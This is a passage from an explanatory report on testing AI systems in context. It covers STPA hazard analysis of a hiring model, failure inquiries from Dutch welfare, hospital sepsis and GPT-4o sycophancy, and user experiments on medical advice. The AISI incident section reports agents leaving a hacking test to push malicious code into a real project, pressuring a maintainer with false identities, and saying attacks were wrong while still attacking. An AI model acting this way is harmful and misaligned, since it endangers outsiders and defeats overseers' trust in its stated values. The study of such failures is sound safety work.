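| Nobody who could correct a wrongful rejection knows about it | No | A rejected applicant together with someone who knows the selection criteria |
| The vendor goes on using applicants' data after the company has filled the jobs | No | A privacy lawyer or the vendor's database administrator |

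A model-level test could fully reveal one of the eight hazards. That proportion means little, because an analyst could split the first hazard into a dozen, one for each group the model might underrate. The individual rows are more informative. For example, testing the model on clean text cannot reveal that the upload page scrambles two-column CVs.

Wrongful rejections are especially hard to notice because someone would have to combine what the applicant knows about her own abilities with what the recruiter knows about how the company chose. The applicant does not know how the company chose, and the recruiter has not met her.

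### Who controls whom

Analysts next draw a diagram called a control structure. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to steer something else. It sends control actions down the diagram and gets feedback from below. It has a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls.

| Controller | What it decides | What it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Rules, investigations, orders to change a practice | Complaints, court cases, any audits that companies publish |
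| Vendor | Training data, updates, default settings such as 25 names a page | Support requests, and whether customers renew |
| Employer | Which tool to buy, the job description, the recruiter's deadline | Costs, days taken to fill a job, how well new staff perform |
| Recruiter | Whose application to read, whom to interview, whom to reject | The scores, and what interviewers thought of the people they met |
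| Applicant | Whether to apply, what to write, whether to ask for an accommodation or complain | A standard rejection email |

The applicant controls her own application but has no authority over the recruiter. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but does not control it. Similarly, an applicant's complaint is feedback to the company. They add that confusing the two usually does little harm, because analysts look for missing feedback in a later step anyway.

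The right-hand column has a large gap. The employer learns about the quality of the people it interviewed or hired, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. As long as the new staff perform well, a model that rejects many good people will produce the same management reports as one that rejects few. According to Leveson and Thomas, simply drawing the diagram can make such flaws "painfully obvious".

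The tool's place in the diagram can also change with the rules for using it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon studied a Dutch early-warning system, then in development, that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Doctors control how the hospital uses the system if they are free to ignore its alerts, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, the software in effect controls them. The insurance company could make a similar change without changing the model, by requiring its recruiter to justify in writing every interview with a candidate outside the top 25.

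### Unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to take it, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The insurance company could find one of each:

- *Withheld:* the employer does not offer another form of assessment when a disabled applicant needs one.
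- *Given:* the recruiter rejects an applicant when the software has dropped half of her CV.
- *Mistimed:* the vendor installs a new version of the model when the company has scored only half of the applicants.
- *Stopped too soon:* the recruiter stops reading after 25 names when qualified applicants remain further down.

Each entry contains a "when" because hardly any action is unsafe in all circumstances. Rejecting people, for example, is part of a recruiter's job. The "when" must describe the actual circumstances, whatever the controller believes. The recruiter in the second example may think the CV is thin, but that belief is part of why she acted as she did, which analysts work out in the next step.

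Analysts may not remove an entry from the list just because a safeguard exists. A vendor might say that a bad ranking does no harm, since a recruiter makes the final decision. Leveson and Thomas would keep the bad ranking on the list, because the recruiter may fail too. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation of STPA for software that learns by trial and error, likewise describes STPA as a worst-case method.

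### Scenarios and constraints

A recruiter who spends two minutes on each application needs 50 minutes to read the first page of 25 names and more than 33 hours to read the whole list. If her employer judges her by how quickly she fills a job, she has a good reason to stop after the first page.

She may also wrongly assume that the list ranks applicants by ability, when the 20th and 60th scores differ by less than the model's usual error. She gets no feedback to correct this assumption, because she never sees how the 60th applicant would have performed.

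Leveson and Thomas also want scenarios in which a controller does the right thing but it has no effect, which analysts would miss if they looked only for bad decisions. For example, the recruiter might pick someone from page three after the software has already sent rejections to everyone after page one.

Analysts write constraints by reversing unsafe actions. Here that gives "the recruiter must not stop reading while qualified applicants remain", which she can't obey without reading every application. A more useful constraint addresses the missing feedback by requiring the employer to find out roughly how many qualified people's applications it leaves unread. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, so that designers can compare several.

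One solution is for the recruiter to read 50 applications picked at random from the 975 on later pages, which would take her under two hours. If five of the 50 applicants are qualified, the best estimate is that those pages contain about 98 qualified people. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 210, but even 30 is three times the number of jobs.

Other hazards are easier to remedy. The vendor could hold back updates until the company has filled its vacancies. The upload page could show applicants the text it extracted from their CVs and let them correct it, which would give the company feedback from the people best able to spot errors.

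### What analysts have found in AI systems

Researchers have tried STPA on real AI products, though mostly as demonstrations. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, ran it alongside an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), on image generators that artists use. In FMEA, analysts split a product or process into steps and ask how each could fail. They then score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a priority number.

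Each method produced 22 items for the preparation of training data. Both found a failure that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter that removes non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and the generator would then work badly for artists from those groups.

Only STPA revealed problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical standards might tell the product team too late which data to filter out. A tester with access only to the finished model might notice harmful images but could not trace them to the late message.

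The same researcher led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other, which weakens the comparison. Rismani and colleagues also call the results illustrative and say that different starting assumptions would have changed them.

In the sepsis case, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon identified the hazard that a clinician misdiagnoses a baby after misunderstanding or overtrusting an alert. They point out that an audit of the model's accuracy and fairness could find nothing wrong. Across this case and their other two, an automatic insulin doser and an image generator, they found scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system does faster than anyone revises the safeguards. Analysts of conventional machinery rarely consider such scenarios.

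*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had already extended the control diagram to cover how developers collect data and train a model. The paper tried this version on an automatic emergency brake.

These are all harms that could happen. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon checked their hazards against published research and with experts, which is a reasonable test of plausibility. A stronger test would be to set the list aside, let people use the system for a year, and then count how many of the harms that occurred were on it.

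Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. Other researchers' results are more mixed. According to the literature review in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, two comparisons on autonomous ships favoured STPA, but a comparison of four methods on automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in each. An employer with time for two methods probably has good reason to use STPA and a traditional method.

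### The work involved and the choice of analysts

In the image-generator study, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one stage, not counting preparation, which included interviews with eight industry experts and workshops with 15 artists. Leveson and Thomas describe a larger industrial project on an automated manufacturing process, in which eight people spent a total of about 300 hours over three weeks.

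Opinions differ on whether 300 hours is a lot. Leveson and Thomas report that users find STPA 100 to 1,000 times quicker than traditional methods, but admit they have little carefully collected data. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and proposes using language models to help. That much time may be reasonable for a factory, but it would be far too much for an insurance company filling ten jobs. The vendor could instead do most of the analysis once and leave each customer to examine its own deadlines, procedures and recruiters.

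Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The interviews suggested that STPA and FMEA could usefully structure this work, but that either would be hard to fit into a fast-paced industry.

The results also depend on who takes part. In the image-generator study, both artists and developers said they valued efficiency, diversity and reputation, but only the artists brought up creativity and access to artistic tools. The analysis then included the loss of creativity and the loss of access to these tools. The researchers did not run a version without the artists, so we can't tell whether they would have thought of these losses anyway.

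Drawing on experience, Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team with different kinds of expertise, such as software, operations and maintenance. They warn that a system's designers know it best but may be defensive and dismiss possible faults as already solved, whereas people with a background in testing are usually eager to find problems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several analysts, or deliberately diverse ones, work separately and then compare their lists. They did not try this in their own cases, where one researcher led every analysis.

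A language model can add many scenarios with little effort. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used one to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents across 2,078 computer-based job tasks. Workers in ten of the occupations rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios at 4.03 out of 5 on average. A second language model rated the full set at 4.81, so its ratings may be more lenient than those of people who do the work. Many of the scenarios concerned gradual harms, such as the loss of workers' skills, which incident databases tend to miss because nobody reports them. People still have to decide which of the plausible scenarios matter.

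### Putting numbers on hazards

STPA does not prioritise the insurance company's hazards, because it does not estimate likelihoods. FMEA does produce a ranking, but the scores are mostly judgements. Suppose an analyst scores the unread applications 7 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives a priority number of 504. A colleague who thinks recruiters usually scroll down might agree on severity and detection but score likelihood 2, which lowers the number to 126.

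Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that standard risk formulas also neglect how well people, technology and organisation fit together. Engineers traditionally define risk as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences. Flehmig and colleagues add a variable called socio-technical alignment, or STA:

*R* = STA × {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩}

Here *s* is a scenario, *f* its likelihood and *c* its consequences, and the multiplication sign stands for an interaction. STA runs from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means that good alignment reduces the risk, a value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a value above 1 means that misalignment increases it. STA combines three parts: technical (for example, whether the AI's task and limits are clear to its users), human (operators' competence and trust), and organisational (training and safety culture).

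Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. By the traditional formula, this reduces the risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. But Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions also make the operators' task more complex, and that operators could respond worse if they do not understand the monitor or if it contradicts the AI.

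That is a sensible warning, but Flehmig and colleagues do not settle how to measure or weight the variable's three parts, and they say their case study is not enough to validate the idea. They also accept that ordinary likelihoods can already include these factors without naming them, which creates a risk of double counting. Suppose the insurance company estimates 20 wrongful rejections by watching its recruiters at work. That estimate already reflects their training and deadlines, so multiplying it by an STA of 1.5 to get 30 would count those factors twice. For now, the variable is more useful as a reminder to ask about training and procedures than as a measurement.

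Specialists in much larger risks have similar trouble. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Classical methods assume that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which suits a nuclear reactor better than a general-purpose AI system. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control and excludes algorithmic bias.

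A hiring tool has a narrower job, so its owner can count some things instead of guessing. The company could use its software logs to count how often recruiters open the second page. It would still have to guess other numbers, such as how many people never apply because they expect a machine to reject them.

### What the list leaves out

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete". That completeness covers the ways an action can go wrong, but not the circumstances that might cause it to. An analyst could fill in every box without thinking of applicants who hide keywords in white text to raise their scores.

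An analysis can also miss hazards that lie outside its boundary. All eight hazards above concern a single company. Suppose that five insurers in the same city each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting a particular job applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If they all follow the same vendor's model, it could be as high as 1 in 5. Each insurer would see only its own rejection, so the vendor or the regulator would have to notice the pattern. An analyst can include this hazard by widening the boundary to the whole local job market, but the new boundary will also leave something out.

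## Inquiries into failures and measurements of systems in use

A hazard analysis predicts harm, and those predictions have to be checked against systems that organisations have run. Six cases are documented well enough to show what the system did, what its owners had tested, what went wrong between the model and its surroundings, and who noticed. They vary in how strongly they support the socio-technical view, and in some of them a better test of the model alone would probably have caught the fault.

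### A risk score and a repayment rule

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model used whether a parent was a Dutch citizen as a factor, and that the officials received no explanation for high scores.

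An official who found a mistake then applied a very harsh rule, because the authority, with the courts' support, read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of the childcare bill herself might have to repay the whole year's allowance. If officials suspected bad faith, they could refuse to let her pay in instalments. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the cabinet resigned in 2021.

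A test of the model could have shown that foreign citizenship raised a parent's score, which anyone who read the list of inputs might also have guessed, but it could not have shown that a missing receipt would cost a family its savings. If a false flag leads only to a phone call, a biased score is a nuisance to the people it singles out, but here a false flag could lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

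It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm "a leading role". The Dutch parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials in 2020 put more weight on people and institutions. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), blamed legislators, ministers, the tax authority and the administrative courts. Investigators had also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare, and this did not require a model. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that institutions can turn a model's flag into a disaster, but weaker evidence about the flag itself.

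The parents noticed the problem first, but they objected one at a time, to the same authority that had made the decision, so few outsiders could see a pattern. A lawyer who represented many of them pursued the matter, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with two members of parliament, then exposed the scale of the problem. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality data.

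### Amsterdam's corrected model

Amsterdam's officials knew about such failures and set out to avoid them. In 2019 they began designing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been doing this by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem.

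Amsterdam's data scientists trained a welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender and nationality. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. Journalists working on Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained the code and designed tests for it. The city ran the tests on its own records because privacy law prevented it from sharing those records.

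The original model produced these figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those not worth investigating, share it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, share it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The measures conflict partly because the two groups differed in the data. The figures imply that staff labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. When those shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

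The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team then ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to send Dutch nationals and women to investigators without good reason.

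To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the applicant had a non-Western one, and did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. After retraining, the gap between nationalities almost vanished. Nobody tried to remove the gap between men and women. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, whom the original model had wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse after the correction. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

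In the city's internal tests, the new model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city described the model in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch authorities describe their algorithms. It said there that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised human oversight. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Training and written instructions would help guard against automation bias.

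In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

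The city's threshold can explain the extra investigations. Everyone who scored above 0.56 was sent for investigation. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the city's benefit recipients. If the score is read as a probability, evidence that raises a 50 per cent chance to 56 per cent raises a 7 per cent chance only to about 9 per cent. An applicant just over the threshold may therefore have been very unlikely to need investigating. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was the cause, and points out that the city could easily have raised it.

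The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. At a rate 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. Even if the model were equally likely to be wrong about either sex, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

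The city's own evaluation was more favorable to the model. An account of the project on the research site openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's bias analysis as inconclusive and reports that the number of false positives fell. The accounts disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which would have been the obvious way to compare the two methods. "Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the bias result. An inconclusive result was enough to end the project, because the city had made ruling out discrimination a condition.

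More than a year earlier, in March 2022, the Participation Council had advised the city to abandon Smart Check. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had first heard about the model in late 2021. Its members objected that the model used age as an input, that residents had no democratic control over such algorithms, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission had all approved the model.

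The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. The council had found faults that the team agreed were worth fixing, and its point about the 3 per cent was close to the problem that later produced too many flags in the pilot. But it did not predict that the bias would reverse, and it would probably have opposed a fairer model too. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council as a whole would never have supported the idea. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the journalists that "everyone was against it".

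In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, which had cost about €535,000. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but never corrected, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The pilot exposed problems before the city committed itself, as a field test should. But stopping it makes welfare checks fairer only if the caseworkers are fairer than the model, which nobody has shown.

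### Two hospital models, measured from outside

A model can also predict its target well and still direct help to the wrong people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines such a model, which American hospitals used to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme of extra care. The model predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost in the coming year, and the hospital in the study automatically considered the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted costs for a place.

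The model predicted patients' health care costs as a proxy for their need for care. It did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a developer who tested its cost predictions would have been satisfied. But the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

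Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share of Black patients among those selected would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the hospital replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. A usable model would not reach this ideal. When they trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from about 14 to about 27 per cent.

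The harm arose because spending was unequal, the model learned that pattern accurately, and the hospital treated expected cost as a measure of need. Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy was hiding it. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the gap.

Outside researchers noticed the bias because they could compare the model's scores with patients' costs and actual health, which the developers' test did not allow. They did not need to watch anyone use the model, so the case is a poor argument for field testing as such. It does support asking people who understand American healthcare what the model ought to predict. The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as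 cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

The Epic sepsis model failed in a different way, because it was much less accurate in a hospital than its vendor had reported. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, built the model into software that hundreds of hospitals use. The model repeatedly calculates the chance that a patient has or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

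*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of the stays it flagged were false alarms.

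Even correct alerts were often of little use, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 hospital stays. A hospital would have to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to reach one such patient. The AUC does not measure this because it ignores what the staff already know.

A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests why the vendor's figures and the hospital's could differ so much. The AUC was 0.87 when the study counted predictions from the patient's entire stay, 0.62 when it counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when it counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so the model's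 predictions seem to have reflected doctors' suspicions, which it picked up from the record.

That is an interaction between software and staff, and it can easily raise a model's score in a test on past records. Such a test can also expose the interaction if the testers consider when a prediction would be useful, as Kamran and colleagues did. Both studies show that the model was weak on these patients, but neither measured how nurses and doctors responded to the alerts, so they don't show how much harm it did. Epic has since replaced the version behind the 2021 figures. The revised version, released in 2022, relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

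### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update. Results from automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good. Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of real users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's researchers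 had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge how it comes across, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers weighed these concerns against good scores and satisfied users and chose to launch, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

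OpenAI's account of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. This resembles the accidents Leveson describes, in which every component passes its own test, although here the components were changes to a single model.

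The A/B test favoured the faulty version even though it involved real users in their ordinary lives, which counts against the view that field testing finds what model-level testing misses. The test measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for approval, so a flattering model would do well in both training and the test. A set of fixed prompts that checked whether the model would agree with a bad idea might well have caught the fault with no users involved. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

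The model-level test could not have given OpenAI a reason to look for the problem. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown a great deal within a year. An agreeable answer does little damage when the question is about a choice of font, but it can be dangerous when someone is thinking of stopping their medication.

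Within days, OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday night, engineers changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to let judgements from hands-on testing block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

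### One test, seven models

Among these cases, the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is the best evidence that models themselves differ. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of hacking ability in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the agents' full ability, the testers gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

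Some agents acted outside the simulation. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The set-up both encouraged the agents' behaviour and made it possible. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because testers had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need that instruction. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

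But five of the seven models tested took no unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in their 44 combined runs. AISI ran the challenge 122 times in all and found such actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. The other was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough, because the faulty instructions affected only some runs, and Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Even so, Mythos 5 took such actions in 21 per cent of its runs, against about 1 per cent for all the other models together, which is a large difference under broadly the same conditions.

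The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine and alerted staff, who stopped every run within an hour. Outside AISI, the maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several instances the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being alert.

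The institute's researchers later replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the notes that the model had kept on its progress, adding up to 16 pieces of information which showed or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

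When the researchers stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 directly, it often replied that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A developer who tested these models with direct questions would have got reassuring answers. This supports the claim that some tests of a model mislead. The test that exposed the gap was longer and closer to the real task than direct questioning, but it was also run on models alone, without users or a workplace.

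Newer models sometimes did better. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replays, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still often did. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it more often treated its situation as a possible alignment test, in which case its good behaviour might not carry over to real work. But in September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

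The scenario stayed the same while the models changed, so these differences are due to the models, whatever the underlying cause. The set-up also mattered, and AISI is working on both. It is tightening network access and adding live monitoring so that containment does not depend on a model behaving well, and it is studying what caused the bad behaviour.

### From six cases to a rate

These cases are strong evidence that model-level tests, as organisations actually run them, are not enough. The systems in Amsterdam, at OpenAI and in the hospitals all had satisfactory test results before problems emerged. The cases don't show how often this happens, because the systems were not chosen at random.

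Investigations prompted by complaints can find serious bias without showing how common it is. Suppose that 2,000 public agencies use risk scores, and that journalists have time to examine ten closely. They would reasonably pick the ones that draw complaints, and they might find serious bias in all ten whether 1,500 of the agencies had biased systems or only 50 did. Lighthouse Reports has investigated welfare-fraud algorithms in five European countries and found evidence of discrimination. The findings are worrying, but they don't include a count of systems that worked without discriminating. Many agencies could not supply such a count. Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

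Selection also works in the other direction, because the best-documented failures may come from organisations that are more careful than most. Careless ones may have worse failures that nobody has recorded. Amsterdam handed over its documents at once, largely because it had worked so hard on fairness, while in other investigations the journalists spent more than a year trying to get similar material. OpenAI and AISI published accounts of their own mistakes.

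Hindsight distorts the lessons too. Kroll and colleagues observe that accident researchers often recognise system-level problems only in retrospect. OpenAI's testers look perceptive because we know what followed. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not report how often testers felt something was off about a version that turned out to be fine. If they felt this about every update, their unease was of little use as a warning. The same applies to Amsterdam's Participation Council, because advisory bodies object to many projects and people remember the objections that proved right.

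The July 2026 test is less exposed to these problems because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, including the uneventful ones. It can therefore give a rate for each model under those conditions, though not for ordinary use. A researcher could do something similar for public agencies using the Dutch register, which lists both current and retired algorithms. They could draw 50 entries at random and measure errors by group in each, whether or not anyone had complained. Unlike a collection of scandals, this sample would provide an estimate of how common the problem is, although it would miss systems that agencies had failed to register.

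## Experiments comparing a model tested alone with the same model in people's hands

An experiment can keep the model the same and change only whether a person uses it, which an inquiry can't do. Medical advice suits this kind of experiment because doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand.

### Medical advice with and without a human user

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The list for a case like this includes meningitis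 and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could talk to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each person handled one or two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

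| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

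On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when tested alone, but in about 69 per cent of their conversations with participants. Much of this drop seems to come from participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

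The second loss was larger. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it off their final list. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Some of the errors came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

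The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose, which is the decision that matters most to a patient's safety.

The fall from 94.9 to under 34.5 per cent probably overstates the loss of practical benefit. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants wrote short ones. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, where the models alone were right only 56.3 per cent of the time, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better, or worse if they were frightened.

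### Why exams and simulated patients gave the wrong answer

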